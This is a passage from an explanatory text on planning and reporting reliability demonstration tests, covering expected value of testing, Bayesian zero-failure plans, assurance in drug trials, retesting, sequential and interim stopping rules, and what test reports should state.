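To compare tests by their value, a buyer has to assign a number to each outcome. In the 80/20 example, good systems fail once in 1,000 uses and poor ones once in 50. Suppose accepting a good system gains the buyer 10 units of money, accepting a poor one loses 100, and rejecting a system gains or loses nothing.

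Accepting a system without a test is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12 units on average. A buyer who cannot test should therefore reject it. If the buyer accepts only systems that complete 299 uses without a failure, the average value is 0.593 × 10 − 0.0005 × 100, or about 5.9 units, before the cost of the test. Other plans compare as follows:

| | No test, accept all | 50 uses, no failures allowed | 299 uses, no failures allowed | 628 uses, two allowed |
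|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 100% | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Value before the cost of testing | −12 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Value if each use costs 0.01 units | −12 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The 50-use test has much higher assurance than the 299-use test but is worth almost nothing. With these payoffs, accepting a system is worthwhile only if the probability that it is good exceeds 100/110, or 91%. Fifty uses without a failure raise that probability from 80% to 91.3%, which is barely enough. A test of fewer than 48 uses would be a waste of money, because even a pass could not raise the probability to 91% and the buyer would reject the system whatever the result.

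Decision theorists call this kind of value the expected value of sample information, a concept that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised in the 1960s. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible test result, find the decision with the highest expected value.
2. Average these values, weighting each by the probability of the result.
3. Subtract the value of the best decision without a test.

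In the example, the best decision without a test is to reject, which is worth 0, so a pass-or-fail result from the 299-use test is worth 5.9 units. Perfect knowledge of the system would be worth 8 units, and no test can be worth more.

A buyer who also sees the number of failures can get more than 5.9 units of value from the test. Under this prior, a system that fails once in 299 uses has a 98% chance of being good, well above the 91% threshold. Accepting such systems too would raise the value of the same 299 uses to 7.4 units. The demonstration test rejects them because its standard of proof does not depend on the buyer's prior.

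The best test for this buyer may also be shorter than the standard one. If each use costs 0.01 units, the most valuable zero-failure test has 157 uses and is worth 4.4 units after costs. Passing it demonstrates the requirement with only 79% confidence. That may be enough for a buyer who trusts the 80/20 prior, but not for a regulator who doubts it.

The developer's payoffs are usually different. A developer who receives 10 units for any system that passes would expect 8.3 units from the 50-use test and 5.9 from the 299-use test, so they would prefer the shorter test. This is a good reason not to let the developer choose the standard of proof.

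### Disagreements about costs

The main objection to such calculations is that people rarely agree on the payoffs. Suppose a colleague of the buyer thinks a poor system would lose only 30 units. Accepting without a test is then worth 2 units, while after testing costs the 50-use plan is worth 4.9 units and the 299-use plan 2.9. The colleague would therefore choose the 50-use plan, a different test from the buyer's. Payoffs are even harder to estimate if a failure could kill someone or destroy a company's reputation.

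Temple and Robertson decided against this approach for their method of planning drug trials. They argue that it needs more assumptions, such as the cost of each study and the time to market, and that statisticians would have to explain the complexity to colleagues. They prefer to present the risks and let decision makers weigh them. This makes the method easier to use, but the decision makers still have to judge how bad each outcome would be.

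A planner may not need to know the costs precisely. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, chooses the number of trials that minimises the cost of testing plus the expected cost of a failure in service. Let c be the cost of one trial, m the number of uses after the test, and K the cost of a failure that ends the system's service. Rahrouh prefers a beta prior with parameters 1 and 0, which gives a system that has completed n trials without a failure an n/(n + m) chance of completing all m uses. The expected total cost is then

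nc + K · m/(n + m)

and the number of trials that minimises it is

n = √(Km/c) − m

For 100 future uses, a trial cost of 1 unit and a failure cost of 10,000 units, the best number of trials is 900. Raising the failure cost to 40,000 units increases it to 1,900. The best number of trials grows roughly with the square root of the failure cost, so a fourfold error in that cost changes the number by a factor of only about two.

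Rahrouh also shows how a fixed reliability target can affect a test plan. In one example, a system has to perform ten future tasks of three types with at least a 90% chance of no failure. A failure would cost 10,000 units, and each trial costs 20 or 50, depending on the type of task. Meeting the target takes 258 trials, which cost 10,770 units, more than the failure itself. If a failure cost 1,000,000 units, the target would have no effect, because the best plan would already have 795 trials and a 96.6% chance of no failure.

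These plans assume that no failure occurs during the test, so they leave out the risk of not passing. The developer with b = 499 would have a 36% chance of completing the 900 trials without a failure. Rahrouh also acknowledges that it may be hard to put a precise value on a failure.

### How drug companies use assurance

Drug companies have more published experience with assurance than reliability engineers do. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* (Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues, 2022) reports that GSK used to treat power as the probability of success at major project milestones. Its large final-stage trials nominally had 90% power, but success rates across the industry were lower. Since 2017, GSK's project teams have routinely calculated assurance when asking its governance committees to endorse a study.

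Best (2015) illustrates the difference with a trial that has 90% power if a drug's effect is 2 points. Experts think there is a 10% chance that the effect is 3 points, a 40% chance that it is 2 points, 30% that it is 1 point and 20% that there is none. Averaging the power over these possibilities gives an assurance of 57%.

GSK obtains such beliefs through structured interviews with experts. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes the resulting distributions as a firm basis for the company's internal decisions. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework* (Crisp, Miller and colleagues, 2018) recommends evaluating the probability of success at the design stage to support funding decisions and improve the trial.

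Stylianou and colleagues applied the method to a proposed trial in Kenya of sunflower seed oil as a skin treatment for very small newborns. A panel of nine experts put the chance that the oil reduced deaths at 66%, and thought that any reduction would be between 1% and 50%. One million simulated trials gave a 47% chance of success, defined as a statistically significant reduction of at least 15%. They also gave a 45% chance of a clearly negative result and an 8% chance of something in between, so the trial was likely to give a clear answer.

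A larger trial would probably not have helped much. If all reductions from 1% to 50% are equally likely, the prior probability of a reduction of at least 15% is 0.66 × 35/49, which is also 47%. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the trial until after the partnership behind it had ended, so nobody could compare the forecast with a result.

Companies also calculate how an early trial would change the assurance of a later one. In a made-up example from Temple and Robertson, a new drug has an even chance of being no better than a placebo, and the final trials have an assurance of 21%. This assurance rises to 39% if a small first trial succeeds, and to 60% if a larger second trial also succeeds. Skipping the small trial saves time, but success in the larger trial alone raises the assurance only to 47%.

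The extra trial also stops some drugs that work. With both early trials, the drug has a 19% chance of reaching the final trials and about an 11% chance overall of succeeding in them. Without the extra trial, these chances rise to 32% and 15%. However, including it reduces the average number of participants needed from about 670 to 450, and the number per successful drug from roughly 4,500 to 3,900.

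*Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues, 2022), written for a European industry group, recommends fixing the decision rules before a trial begins. In its example of an Alzheimer's drug, the company continues if there is more than a 70% probability that the benefit exceeds 2 points on a memory and thinking scale. It stops if there is more than a 90% probability that the benefit is below 3 points, and otherwise considers further evidence. Before the trial, the chances of continuing, stopping and considering further evidence are 59%, 32% and 9%. If the trial succeeds, the chance of success in the next one rises from 63% to 91%.

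Neither Abellan and colleagues nor Temple and Robertson recommend a general target for assurance. A company might accept a low chance of success for a disease that has no treatment, but want a higher one in a crowded market. Their illustrative examples cannot show whether real forecasts are accurate. A company could test its own forecasts by checking whether about 60% of its past trials with an assurance near 60% succeeded.

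### Testing again after a failure

A system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the developer can make five independent attempts, the system's chance of passing at least once can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A buyer who hears only about the successful attempt would believe the confidence level was 95%, when it is about 77% for the whole procedure.

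Retesting is most harmful when many systems narrowly miss the requirement. For the buyer who received 1% good systems and 99% that just missed, 13% of the systems that passed on a single attempt were good. If each system were allowed up to five attempts, only about 4% of those that passed would be good.

However, refusing all retests would reject some good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses passes the 299-use test 74% of the time, and a second attempt raises this to 93%. The buyer can allow retests safely by agreeing on the maximum number of attempts beforehand and making every attempt stricter. With five attempts at 99% confidence, each requiring 459 uses without a failure, a system at the limit has just under a 5% chance of passing at least once.

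Another solution is to pool the results of all attempts. Suppose a system fails four 299-use tests and then passes the fifth. If it failed once in each of the first four, the total is 4 failures in 1,495 uses. In a single planned test of that length, this result would demonstrate the requirement with more than 99.9% confidence. If it failed three times in each of the first four, the total would be 12 failures and the confidence only about 73%.

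Developers often repair a system between tests, so earlier failures may no longer reflect its reliability. The buyer still needs to know about them, because if the repair did not work, the next test is another test of the same system.

### Stopping a test early

A zero-failure test can stop at the first failure because the result is already certain. Stopping then shortens the test on average without changing the probability of passing. In the 80/20 example, the 299-use test would take 217 uses on average. A poor system would usually fail early, after about 50 uses on average.

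Sequential tests can also stop early with a pass. After each use, the testers calculate how probable the results so far would be at two failure rates, such as a target of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 1 in 100, and divide the first probability by the second. Each successful use multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The system passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it drops below one tenth.

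Under these rules, a system passes after 332 uses without a failure, 587 with one failure, or 842 with two. It fails if the second failure comes within the first 256 uses or the third within the first 511. The threshold of 20 ensures that a system exactly at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses passes about 96% of the time and needs about 410 uses on average. The fixed plan that allows two failures in 628 uses passes such a system 97% of the time. A system that fails once in 50 uses typically fails the sequential test after about 100 uses.

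If a system's true rate lies between the two rates being compared, the likelihood ratio can stay between its thresholds for a long time. Planners therefore usually set a maximum test length and recalculate the risks with that limit.

Schmieder recommended in 2012 that US operational tests include such early exits. The old US military handbook on reliability testing, MIL-HDBK-781, explains that sequential plans accept very reliable equipment and reject very unreliable equipment sooner than fixed tests with similar risks. According to Schmieder, the Defense Department had almost stopped using sequential testing after this handbook was limited to guidance in 1996 and a related one was cancelled in 2002. Commercial companies still used sequential testing when they needed to get a product to market quickly. If they also needed a good estimate of the failure rate, for example to set warranty terms,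 they could continue the test after the decision.

### Predicting the result partway through

Testers can recalculate assurance during a test by updating the design prior with the results so far, which gives the predictive probability of success. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success in late stage drug development* (2021) describes how this probability changes as interim results arrive from a drug trial.

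Suppose the developer with b = 499 has completed the first 300 uses of the 628-use test, which allows two failures. The chance of passing was 83% at the start and now depends on the number of failures so far:

| Failures in the first 300 uses | Chance of passing the whole test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 or more | 0% |

With two failures, the developer is still almost 99% sure that the system meets the requirement. But the test allows no more failures, so the system has only a 36% chance of passing. The developer might stop to save the remaining 328 uses, or decide that this chance justifies running them.

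Planners can set a threshold for this decision in advance. A presentation published by the European Medicines Agency gives the example of stopping a trial if its predicted chance of success falls below 15%. In the 628-use test, the predicted chance would fall below 15% if the system failed twice in the first 100 uses.

Stopping a test because a pass has become unlikely does not weaken the standard of proof, since it can only reduce the number of bad systems that pass. After 300 uses without a failure, the predicted chance of passing is 98%, but that prediction cannot replace the remaining 328 uses. A developer who wants the option of declaring a pass at that point has to include it in the plan from the beginning and allow for it when calculating the confidence level.

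### What a test report should state

A reader can confuse confidence with assurance if a report gives only a percentage, such as "95% probability of success". To avoid this, a test report should state:

- the requirement, including what counts as a failure;
- the test plan, any rules for stopping early, and when the testers fixed them;
- the number of trials and failures, including those from earlier attempts and abandoned tests;
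- the confidence level, and whether the upper limit for the failure rate is one-sided or two-sided;
- for a Bayesian verdict, the analysis prior and the probability of meeting the requirement before and after the test;
- the pass probability at several failure rates, including the limit and the developer's target;
- the assurance, if anyone calculated it, with its date and the design prior.

The report should also explain where the design prior came from. Stylianou and colleagues recommend reporting the assurance with a summary of the prior, a description of how the experts arrived at it, and any conflicts of interest. In their study, five of the nine panel members had helped design the trial whose chances of success they were judging.

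For the 80/20 system, a clear report might read: "The system completed 299 uses without failure. This demonstrates a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Before the test, the developer estimated a 59% chance of passing." If the developer had estimated 30% or 90%, only the last sentence would change.
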